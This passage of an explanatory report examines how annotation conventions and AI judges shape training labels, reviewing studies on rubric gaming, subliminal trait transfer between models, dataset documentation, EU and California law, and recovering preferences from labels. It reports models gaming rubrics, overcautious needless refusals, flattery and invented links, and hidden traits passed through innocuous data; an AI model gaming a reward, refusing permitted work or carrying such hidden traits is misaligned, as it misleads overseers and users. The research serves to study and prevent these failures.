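*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to the whole list. But leaving criteria out can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

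### Do AI judges follow the definitions they are given?

In an online game, the comment "you are awful at this" might count as toxic but might not count as hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, use this example to ask whether a language model that labels comments applies the user's definition or one it already has.

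*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested nine models on several sets of comments that people had labelled for toxicity, hate or offensiveness. When the researchers gave the models a definition from the wrong dataset, the models adjusted to it. They flagged 7 to 12 percentage points fewer comments than the human annotators when given narrow definitions of hate speech, and 13 points more when given the broadest definition, which came from gaming.

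The models' own understanding of a concept still mattered. The researchers asked each model to explain a concept such as toxicity in its own words, and measured how close the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations labelled more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. Giving the models the correct definition raised their average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Further instructions or examples corrected 34.8% of the labels that the models got wrong when told only the concept's name.

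A user could not tell from a model's stated confidence whether it had the right definition, because average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% either way.

But the study may exaggerate how hard the models are to correct, because it treats the human labels as the correct answers. One of the wrong definitions, written for hate speech in comments on Fox News, gave an average accuracy of 82.6%, slightly higher than the correct definitions. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may fit some other definition better than the official one. If so, in some of their "errors" the models correctly applied a definition that the annotators hadn't followed. The study also used fairly old models, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, although the larger ones were not consistently easier to correct.

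### Three judges, one specification

AI judges also disagree about longer documents, such as the model specification OpenAI publishes, which states in detail how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve a company's IT costs.

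The researchers gave three AI judges the full specification and had them check 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42.

The researchers attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the specification rather than to carelessness. For example, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. In another case, a model used an invented example to explain how a bank might assess loans. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the answer, while o3 objected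 that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

The judges therefore differ in more than strictness. A chatbot trained with one of them could learn that judge's reading of "accurate" or "advice", although the specification would be the same whichever judge the developer used. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

Disagreement between models can also help find faults in the specification. A majority of judges flagged all five OpenAI models in 9.7% of cases where the models' answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where they were most alike. The researchers found that some of these requests set two principles against each other. For example, if a request might be dangerous but could have a legitimate purpose, refusing fails to "assume best intentions", while answering may break the safety rules.

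### Subliminal learning

An AI judge may also pass on a trait unrelated to the rubric. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which one model acquires a trait from another through data that doesn't mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

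The usual explanation is that the two models started out the same. If so, each training step that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's parameters toward the teacher's, and the student can pick up the teacher's preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this transfer therefore requires a shared starting point.

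*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that sharing a starting model with the teacher matters a great deal, though it isn't strictly required. When teacher and student had identical starting models from the small Pythia family, 97% of students became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in the comparison group, and the probability rose by 35 percentage points in a typical successful run. When the two models had different initial settings and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students passed that mark, and the typical rise was 0.8 points.

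Other conditions are in dispute. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues got the effect with full training in one small model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect largely disappears if the system prompt, the standing instruction given to a chatbot, differs between training and testing. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt used in training and in 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training.

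A judge can have a similar effect without writing any of the training text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a student model wrote number lists and a copy of the same model, told to love an animal, judged them. The researchers built preference pairs from the lists that this instruction made most and least likely. Training on the pairs increased the student's preference for that animal, and swapping the labels reduced it. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas.

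Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to current practice by using the judge's scores as the reward in GRPO. They detected a transferred preference in 17 of 46 combinations of model, judge, text type and animals. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7% and hardly changing which animals the students named. They detected no transfer when the judge was a different model, even a larger one from the same family. When they told judges to like rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the students' answers shifted in 4 of 12 settings.

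None of these experiments used a rubric. The judges' preferences were based on the probability they assigned to each text, which may carry more of a hidden trait than yes-or-no verdicts on written criteria. The usual explanation also depends on the judge and the trained model sharing a starting point, so it gives no reason to expect the same effect from human annotators. Still, the results are a reason to choose a judge built on a different model from the one being trained. Reading the labels would not reveal the problem, since a preference for some lists of numbers over others has no visible connection to a fondness for cats.

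### Is it still worth writing the rules down?

Rubrics have an advantage over preference pairs because people can inspect them for faults. Mahmoud and colleagues could calculate that 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something only because the criteria were written down. In preference pairs, the same bias would show up only indirectly, for example as a tendency for longer answers to win.

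Rules are also quicker to change. Mu and colleagues added their rule-based reward to an overcautious reward model and cut needless refusals by 16 percentage points, without collecting new ratings for the reward model. But they expect the method to be harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, where quality doesn't break down easily into yes-or-no statements. For those tasks, they suggest using rules for easily detected faults and human ratings for the rest.

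That division seems sensible. Rules work well for questions like whether a refusal contains an apology, but for broader qualities the evidence so far is that models learn to satisfy the rubric at the expense of the answer. Even for simple criteria, an auditor would need to know which judge applied the rubric as well as what the rubric said, because the models trained with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as judges had the same rubrics and turned out differently.

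## What do papers, datasets and laws record about how labels were made?

Research papers usually report who the annotators were and how many items they labelled. Far fewer include the annotation guidelines, and very few explain how the team decided disputed cases. EU and California laws mention labelling, but neither requires developers to publish their annotation guidelines.

### What research papers report

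The largest count comes from *Who Annotates in NLP* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). It searched the titles and abstracts of language technology papers from 2018 to 2025, drawn from the field's main conferences and one journal, for terms such as "annotator" or "human evaluation". Of the papers that matched, 1,603 described human annotation. These contained 2,667 separate annotation tasks, since one paper may have some people write summaries and others rate them.

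The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro read the papers and filled in a 26-category form for each task. The researchers had completed the same form by hand for 41 other papers. The model matched their final answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people had matched each other.

The table shows the share of tasks for which papers gave each detail.

| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
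| Where the annotators came from | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Number of items | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| Number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| A measure of agreement | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| Guidelines that readers can obtain | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Method of settling disagreements | 22.6% | 24.4% |
| Training for annotators | 12.9% | 21.0% |

The paper gives higher percentages for agreement than the table does because it divides by the number of measures named, and some tasks have several. The table divides by the number of tasks.

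The share of tasks with available guidelines nearly doubled, but this is one of the less reliable figures. Two people checking the same task agreed only 66% of the time on whether readers could obtain the guidelines. Gemini's instructions also allowed it to count a broken link, while the human checkers needed a working one. The search terms favoured papers that made a point of mentioning annotation, so the rates for all papers may be lower.

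Reporting on disagreements hardly improved. Across both periods, papers described how disagreements were settled for 637 tasks, 336 of them by majority vote. Annotators discussed the disputed items, or an expert or extra annotator decided them, in only 219 tasks, or 8% of the total. Some of the other tasks had just one annotator, so they had no disagreements to settle. A majority vote produces a label without anyone having to give a reason, so it leaves no rule to write down.

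*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) found much the same in 314 papers that introduced text datasets and reported human annotation or checking. Most teams that reconciled labels used majority votes, and few papers mentioned training annotators or running a pilot study.

Reporting improved steadily until 2021 and more slowly after 2022, the year the field's main association introduced a checklist for authors. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist caused a substantial immediate improvement. A large conference had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, so some authors may have already changed their habits.

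Papers consistently gave less detail about how people judged a model's output than about how they built a dataset. Judging output is more like the rating used in RLHF. However, these were researchers' evaluations, and the figures don't show how companies document the ratings they train on.

An earlier study, *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019), examined 164 papers, most of which trained models to classify Twitter posts. Of the 74 that used newly collected human labels, 43% reported giving annotators definitions or examples, 47% had no information about instructions, and almost a quarter didn't say who the annotators were. The 43% can't be compared directly with the later figures for guidelines, because a paper could count towards it by describing its instructions without making them available.

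The 2019 study did not record how teams settled disagreements. A 2021 follow-up by Geiger, Cope and colleagues, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, added a question about this and covered 200 papers from many fields. Only 45 seemed to have new human labels, and the new question applied to just the six of those that said several people had labelled the same items. Of the 103 papers that used human labels, 58 relied entirely on labels that somebody else had collected, so their readers depend on whatever documentation came with the dataset.

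### Four documentation formats

Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard forms for documenting datasets.

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. A data statement describes the language variety, the people who produced the text, and the backgrounds of the annotators and of those who wrote the guidelines.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a dataset's creators document it in a datasheet, from the reasons for creating it to its maintenance. In a short section on labelling, they state whether they did any, describe it, and say whether they kept the "raw" data. They could truthfully write that annotators rated each response from 1 to 7 without explaining what earned a 7. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not meant to demonstrate that the labels measure what they are supposed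 to measure (construct validity).

Data Cards are structured summaries of datasets, developed at Google. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, made 22 of them with 12 teams, using a template that covers 31 aspects of a dataset. The version in Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* has fields for annotators' instructions and the policy on disagreements. It also has a field for an atypical example, which might show a labelling convention, and one for the number of human labels, which would not. In one case, filling in a card made the dataset's creators realise that they needed a shared understanding of the vocabulary used in labelling.

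*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) contains the most probing questions about labelling. Dataset creators who answer them give the exact instructions, explain how they tested the wording, report any analysis of disagreements and describe how they turned individual answers into final labels.

Díaz and colleagues illustrate the form with an imaginary project in which annotators rate 20,000 Twitter posts for toxicity. In the completed form, the researchers disclose that they chose several posts they considered unambiguously toxic and rejected any annotator who disagreed. Someone who read only the instructions would not know that the researchers' own view of toxicity had determined who could be an annotator. But the annotators saw each post without the surrounding conversation, so they had to guess whether an insult was a joke between friends, and the form has no question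 about how they guessed.

The table applies the four formats to OpenAI's ratings that favoured answers with a US suicide hotline number.

| Format | What a full answer would include | What a reader still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Where annotators and guideline writers were from | Whether their location affected the ratings |
| Datasheet | The rating scale, and whether the raw data survive | What annotators rewarded |
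| Data Card | The instructions and the policy on disagreements | How annotators filled gaps in the instructions |
| CrowdWorkSheets | The exact instructions and an analysis of disagreements | Any preference that all the annotators shared |

A completed datasheet can still contain little detail about labelling. The datasheet in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced a dataset of moral judgments, answers the labelling question with "Yes, as described in Appendix A" and says the creators did not save the raw data. They provided the exact forms annotators used, so a reader can see the questions. But if "raw" includes each annotator's answers, nobody can now check how often the annotators disagreed.

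*MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) presents a version of the datasheet for experts who describe datasets that other people made. This version omits all the labelling questions because the experts could answer them only if the datasets' creators had already published the answers.

These are single examples, and better datasheets exist. Gebru and colleagues wrote sample datasheets for two well-known datasets, but chose those two largely because their creators had documented them well. When Pushkarna and colleagues brought together 30 experts from 16 teams at their company, the experts quickly came up with examples of bad documentation but could not name any exemplary documentation.

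### Guidelines and rulings

Published guidelines do not show how annotators applied them. One set of guidelines for marking people, places and other entities in English text runs to 72 single-spaced pages. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) argue in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* that even a strict manual leaves annotators free to decide how its rules apply. When a problem turns up later, researchers have to guess what happened. The paper offers no measurements, but its argument fits the experience of Geiger and colleagues, who annotated papers themselves.

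Geiger's team had to decide, for example, what counted as a human label. One paper had used hashtags such as #ProChoice and #ProLife to sort posts by the poster's position on abortion. The team counted these as human labels because the posters had in effect labelled themselves. In the follow-up study, a doctor's diagnosis of high blood pressure counted as a human label, but a script that applied a threshold to blood pressure readings did not. Someone given only the question "Were the labels from human judgment?" could reasonably have decided either case the other way.

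The team published these rulings along with its results. It also changed some rules partway through the first study, so at least two members re-examined all 164 papers under the new rules.

A decision log would keep such rulings in one place. Suppose a company's guidelines tell annotators to favour answers that respect the user's length limit. A user wants a summary of a medical study in 100 words. Answer A has 108 words and covers everything important, while answer B has 95 words but omits the main finding. Two annotators prefer A and one prefers B. The entry might look like this:

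| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Comparison 4217 |
| Guideline | Version 3, "Length limits" |
| Votes before discussion | A, A, B |
| Point in dispute | Does "respect the limit" mean never exceeding it, or staying close to it? |
| Ruling | Prefer A |
| Reason | Leaving out the main finding is worse than running eight words over |
| Similar cases | Allow up to 10% over, except where a form or website enforces the limit |
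| Decided by | Project lead, 12 March |
| Earlier labels | 340 comparisons involving length limits, not rechecked |

An auditor with only the guidelines who found that the chatbot often ran slightly over the limit might conclude that training had failed. With the log, the auditor would learn that annotators were told to accept slight overruns, and could check whether the annotators' choices changed after 12 March.

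The last row shows that the dataset may contain labels made under two different rules. Klie and colleagues note that guidelines usually change during a project. They recommend having annotators work in batches and changing the rules only between batches, so it is clear which version of the rules was used for each label.

A log covers only cases that somebody questioned. If all three annotators had chosen A without hesitation, there would be no entry, nor would there be one for the hotline number if every annotator found it helpful. A team could look for unquestioned conventions by having newcomers label a sample of items from the written documents, then investigating any consistent differences from the existing labels.

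Geiger and colleagues suggest a similar test for papers, which is whether a reader with access to the same kind of annotators could repeat the labelling from the description alone. Such a test would still miss assumptions that the new annotators share with the original ones.

### What AI developers publish

Leading developers publish much more about how they want their models to behave than about what they tell annotators. OpenAI publishes a model specification, and Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude.

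Some of the fullest accounts of annotators' instructions are in older research papers, such as OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT. The public has learned about more recent instructions at OpenAI and Google largely from leaked documents and interviews with workers.

When OpenAI released the first draft of its specification in May 2024, it said it intended to use the text as guidelines for researchers and data labellers. To the extent that labellers work from it, part of their instructions is public.

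Readers of the specification would still not know how annotators interpret it. Even AI judges given the full specification often disagreed about answers to difficult requests, and those are the requests for which annotators most need a convention. Outsiders would probably learn more from a published sample of rulings on such requests than from a longer statement of principles.

### What the law requires

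The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has specific rules on data labelling only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Article 10 requires developers to manage their training data properly, including annotation, labelling and the assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A convention for borderline cases could be such an assumption, although the Act doesn't mention conventions. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover labelling procedures where relevant. A short description might satisfy this without a log of individual rulings.

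As passed, the Act applied these duties from August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI that is part of certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so the current version of the Act may give different dates. Self-driving cars fall largely outside these requirements because the Act leaves vehicles to separate EU legislation.

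Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have had to publish a summary of the content used for training, based on a template from the Commission. The template mainly covers where the data came from and does not require annotators' instructions. Developers must also keep technical documentation that covers how they curated their data. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can enforce these rules from August 2026.

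California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their training data online, including data used for fine-tuning. It covers generative AI released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, with a few exceptions such as systems for national security. Developers must list the types of labels in any labelled data. They must also state whether they cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and why. Describing the labels as "preference ratings" could be enough, even if the developer doesn't explain what annotators preferred.

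Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the California law, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

The legal records with the most detail about labelling have the fewest readers.

| Record | What it must include about labelling | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation for high-risk systems | Labelling procedures, where relevant | Regulators, and outside assessors where the Act requires them |
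| EU documentation for general-purpose models | How the developer curated the data | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU public summary for general-purpose models | Sources of training content, but no annotator instructions | Anyone |
| California summary | Types of labels, and any changes to the data | Anyone |

An EU regulator could therefore learn how annotators labelled the data for a hiring system, but a rejected applicant could not look it up. Recall filings for self-driving cars can likewise meet the legal requirements without mentioning labels.

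### Objections to fuller records

Keeping better records takes time that annotators could spend labelling. Geiger and colleagues found that their careful discussions reduced the number of papers they could cover. They also point out that journals limit the length of articles, and that authors who describe messy decisions invite criticism.

But reconstructing the process later is expensive too. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that checking their sample of 72 tasks by hand cost about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 per task. Processing the large sample with Gemini cost about €3 per task. Neither method could recover what the papers had left out. A team that logs only disputed cases would avoid most of the cost, because it has to discuss those cases anyway.

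Companies may also have good reasons for confidentiality. Pushkarna and colleagues warn that too much transparency can help people attack a system. For example, someone could use a log of borderline rulings on dangerous requests to learn how to word a request so that the chatbot will answer it. Annotators also need privacy, particularly if the records include their backgrounds.

A company could replace names with codes, show sensitive rulings only to auditors, and say what it is withholding. Users of Data Cards wanted to know whether missing information was secret or unknown, and an auditor would have the same question about a missing guideline.

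Annotators may also game the rules once they know them. If they learn that checkers favour answers with sources, they may look for links instead of reading the sources. But keeping the rules secret doesn't prevent this. Díaz and colleagues describe crowdworkers who respond to unclear tasks by trying to guess what the client wants. It makes more sense for the company to publish the rules and keep secret which items it uses to check annotators' work.

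Developers can game documentation too, by treating it as a form to complete. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, but developers can still answer the labelling question with "yes" and a reference to an appendix.

The hardest objection to answer is that people follow rules they can't state. Díaz and colleagues cite a study in which annotators decided whether a text expressed a medical relation, such as a drug treating a disease. Medical experts were more likely than laypeople to mark a relation that the text didn't express, because they already knew it was true. An expert who makes this mistake may sincerely report following the instructions, and a log would contain nothing unusual if all the annotators were experts.

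Recording cases helps a little, because annotators can point to a decision they cannot explain, and someone else may then notice what the decisions have in common. If nobody has noticed or questioned a convention, evidence of it has to come from the labels themselves or from the model trained on them.

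## Can the conventions be recovered from the labels?

Researchers can recover some annotation conventions from finished labels, mainly common ones such as a preference for lists or a dislike of refusals. They propose rules and check how well each one predicts the annotators' choices. Even a rule that predicts well may not be the one annotators had in mind, and this method easily misses rules that rarely apply.

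### Working backwards from choices to principles

In constitutional AI, which Anthropic used to make its chatbot less evasive, a language model compares answers by following written principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process in reverse. They start with preference pairs and look for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to the same choices. The method has five steps:

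1. A language model reads one pair at a time, along with its label, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The program picks one principle at random from each group and drops the others.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, recording whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant.
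5. The program compares these votes with the labels. It discards principles that don't help, as well as any that are relevant to less than 10% of the data. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

Researchers test the list by having a language model use it to predict the labels, preferably on pairs that weren't used to make the list. Random guessing would get 50% of the labels right.

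The last step can discard conventions that rarely apply. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, a principle that favours longer answers might apply to 900 and match the label in 500, for a score of 100. A principle that favours answers with a US hotline number might apply to only 20 pairs but match the label every time. The program would keep the first and discard the second, because the second applies to only 2% of the data. Users can lower the 10% threshold, but then more principles that fit a few pairs by chance will get through.

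The method does well on labels that follow a few simple rules. When Findeis and colleagues made small datasets from three rules each, such as preferring cats to dogs, the extracted principles often came close to the originals. They also reversed the human labels in AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without extracted principles, and 66% with principles extracted from 65 other comparisons.

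Ordinary human labels are harder to explain. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) tested the original method and two improved versions. On artificial data built from five known principles, the extracted lists predicted 92% to 94% of new labels. On Anthropic's harmlessness ratings, the lists from all three versions predicted about 61%. A list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, predicted 57%, probably because the AI judge used its own idea of a good answer. The extracted principles therefore added only about four percentage points.

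Some of the proposed principles were far too specific, such as one that favoured answers engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. The harmlessness ratings may be a particularly difficult case, because Anthropic had let annotators interpret "harmless" for themselves and the two replies often differed only slightly.

The method can still find broad tendencies. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles, selected those that looked like biases and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons from three datasets. A principle favouring "overly lengthy" answers matched 57% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. One favouring numbered lists matched over 70% in AlpacaEval and PRISM, but was relevant to fewer than a fifth of the pairs in each. The researchers doubt that annotators consciously looked for wordy answers. They treat such a match as a reason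 to inspect the data rather than as an explanation of how annotators decided.

### Why a list of principles is not yet a decision rule

The final prediction depends on how the language model combines the principles, which the list leaves open. In the decision-log example, answer A ran slightly over the user's length limit, while answer B kept to it but left out the main finding. Suppose the extracted list has three principles:

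- Select the answer that respects the user's length limit. (Favours B)
- Select the more concise answer. (Favours B)
- Select the answer with the most important information. (Favours A)

A majority vote picks B. Someone who follows the relevant principle with the best record on earlier pairs might pick A. An AI judge could pick either, and the list wouldn't show why. The project lead's ruling in the log set a priority between length and content, but the list doesn't include one.

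In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of combining extracted principles to predict labels, using three preference datasets and six language models. An AI judge that followed the principles correctly predicted 64.5% of held-out labels, and a simple majority vote of the same principles correctly predicted 60.7%. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, so the prediction for the other 27% depended on how the principles were combined.

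They then improved the principles by discarding weak candidates early and rewriting borderline ones using examples where they had failed. The AI judge's accuracy rose only to 65.5%, but the majority vote reached 64.6%, and agreement between the two rose to 78%. This suggests the judge had earlier been filling gaps in the principles with its own preferences. An auditor who can get nearly the same accuracy from a majority vote should probably use it, because anyone can check the count.

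A flowchart would also be easy to check, but small ones did worse than a majority vote, partly because reproducing the vote takes a large flowchart. Clifford and colleagues prove that a flowchart of yes-or-no questions needs at least 2^((*d* − 1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of *d* principles, where *d* is odd. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384.

The same principle can also be interpreted in different ways. When two language models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed about 73% of the time on which answer it favoured. The same model run twice agreed with itself about 81% of the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore inconsistency within each model, and the rest fits the evidence that AI annotators use their own definitions.

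Different models also extracted quite different lists from the same data, and these lists could predict the labels about equally well. An auditor might report one convention after a first run and a different one after a second. *Democratic ICAI* tries to capture more of the possible reasons by having personas debate each comparison, but a richer set of explanations still wouldn't reveal which one the annotators had used.

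### What the answers allow annotators to show

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first ignore the labels and look for ways the two answers in a pair tend to differ. They then ask which of those differences predict the annotators' choices.

An embedding model turns each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few reusable features. It has 32 features and uses about four per pair. The researchers give a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and the model describes the feature, for example as "uses emojis". They keep a description only if another language model can use it to predict the feature on new pairs better than chance.

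In the last step, they fit this formula to the labels, one feature at a time:

P(*a* beats *b*) = σ(*k*₀ + *k*₁*z* + *k*₂*ℓ*)

Here σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model, *z* measures how much more answer *a* has of the feature than answer *b* does, and *ℓ* is the difference in length. The fitted value of *k*₁ is positive if annotators tended to choose answers with the feature, after allowing for length.

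Movva and colleagues call the features on which answers differ "measurable preferences" and the features that predict the labels "expressed preferences". PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values, but their measurable preferences differed. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and these differed mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with "diverse values", and these differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice. PRISM's annotators therefore had less opportunity to show a preference about such content, even if they had one.

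The researchers analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer. The table gives some of the expressed preferences they found.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Share of pairs with the feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | 24% | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23% | −14 |
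| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | 20% | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | 45% | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | 10% | +7 |

Preferences often conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A developer who merges these datasets to train one reward model will blend opposing conventions.

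The researchers measured how much the features left out by comparing them with an ordinary reward model, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Averaged over the datasets, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. That is a lot for about four features per pair, but the remaining third could include many less common conventions.

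Some annotators in Community Alignment also explained their choices, so the features could be checked against their explanations. A language model judged that at least one of a pair's four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of 5,000 cases. With four randomly chosen inactive features, it still found a match in 33.3%. The method clearly picks up some of the reasons annotators give, but the feature descriptions are broad enough that many matches could be accidental. People are also often wrong about why they chose something.

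The result for sustainability shows how an accurate prediction can mislead an auditor about annotators' reasons. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the annotators may just have preferred answers that stick to the question. An auditor might instead conclude that they disliked environmentalism, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Even if the annotators only wanted relevant answers, a reward model could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including when users ask about it.

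Community Alignment records which annotator gave each label, so the researchers could also estimate how much a preference varied between people. The most divisive feature was whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most annotators leaned towards lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

### Changing the labels that follow a convention

Once a method has linked a convention to particular pairs, developers can change the labels on those pairs and observe the effect. In Chatbot Arena, the refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one answer refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

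Movva and colleagues trained one reward model on the original labels and others on labels with up to 1,000 of these choices reversed. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Scores for other abilities, including maths and following instructions, did not change significantly.

This is close to a reward-model version of the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues. The answers and the starting model stayed the same while the labels changed, so the voters' preference for compliance must have contributed to the original reward model's poor safety score. But the researchers created the new labels by reversing old ones instead of having people judge the pairs under a new rule, and they did not go on to train a chatbot.

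Repairing labels by reversing them requires human judgment. A refusal can be right or wrong depending on the request, so a developer who reversed every vote against refusals could easily end up with an overcautious model.

### Finding unwanted habits before training

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether features in preference data can predict how training on that data will change a chatbot. They ran the preferred and rejected answers from Dolci, a public preference dataset, through a language model and used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the model's internal activity. They grouped related features and measured which groups were more common in the preferred answers. They then trained the model on the data with DPO and compared its answers before and after.

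The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much different groups changed for features measured across the whole dataset, but 58% for features tied to particular kinds of prompt. Many of these prompt groups made up about 0.1% of the data, so their effects were harder to detect. The test also used prompts from Dolci itself, so predictions for unfamiliar prompts might be worse.

The analysis found that Dolci rewarded compliance with some unsafe requests. After training, the model did refuse fewer harmful requests. The analysis also found narrower problems, including flattery of users who had speculative physics theories and invented web links in answers about sensitive topics.

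The four methods tried for keeping a model from learning an unwanted feature are all meant to cancel that feature's contribution to the reward in the exponential formula.

| Method | What developers do | Effect on excess formatting | Effect on refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remove the examples or words that carry the feature | Among the best when it removed individual words or symbols | Could block a bad habit but not strengthen a good one |
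| Inoculation prompting | Ask for the feature in the prompt during training, then drop that request | Weaker | No consistent improvement |
| Activation steering | Push the model's internal activity towards the feature during training | Weaker | Poor at first, better after a change of method |
| Reward shaping | Deduct points for the feature, or add points to encourage it | Among the best | Most consistent across four models |

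Inoculation prompting explicitly requests a trait in the training prompt. If the prompt already asks for emojis, that request can account for the emojis in a preferred answer, so the model is less likely to learn to use them everywhere. This worked fairly well in the experiments with deliberately planted traits, such as the goblin habit, but it did not carry over to refusals.

In the formatting experiments, it was hard to remove one habit alone. When the researchers targeted bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal lines or em dashes, one at a time, the other four usually became less common too. Methods that used sparse autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the formatting.

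Activation steering had a different problem with refusals. When the researchers applied it to the preferred answers, training seemed to weaken the signal used for steering. It worked better on the rejected answers, where the data had been training the model not to refuse.

Habits that appeared only with certain prompts were the hardest to remove. The researchers chose four, and the best available method reduced each of them on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable. Another of the four, writing fan fiction on objectionable themes, persisted even after they filtered out the matching preference pairs. They found many more similar examples in the data from an earlier stage of training, so an auditor who checks only the preference labels could miss the main source of a habit.

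### Rebuilding instructions for image labels

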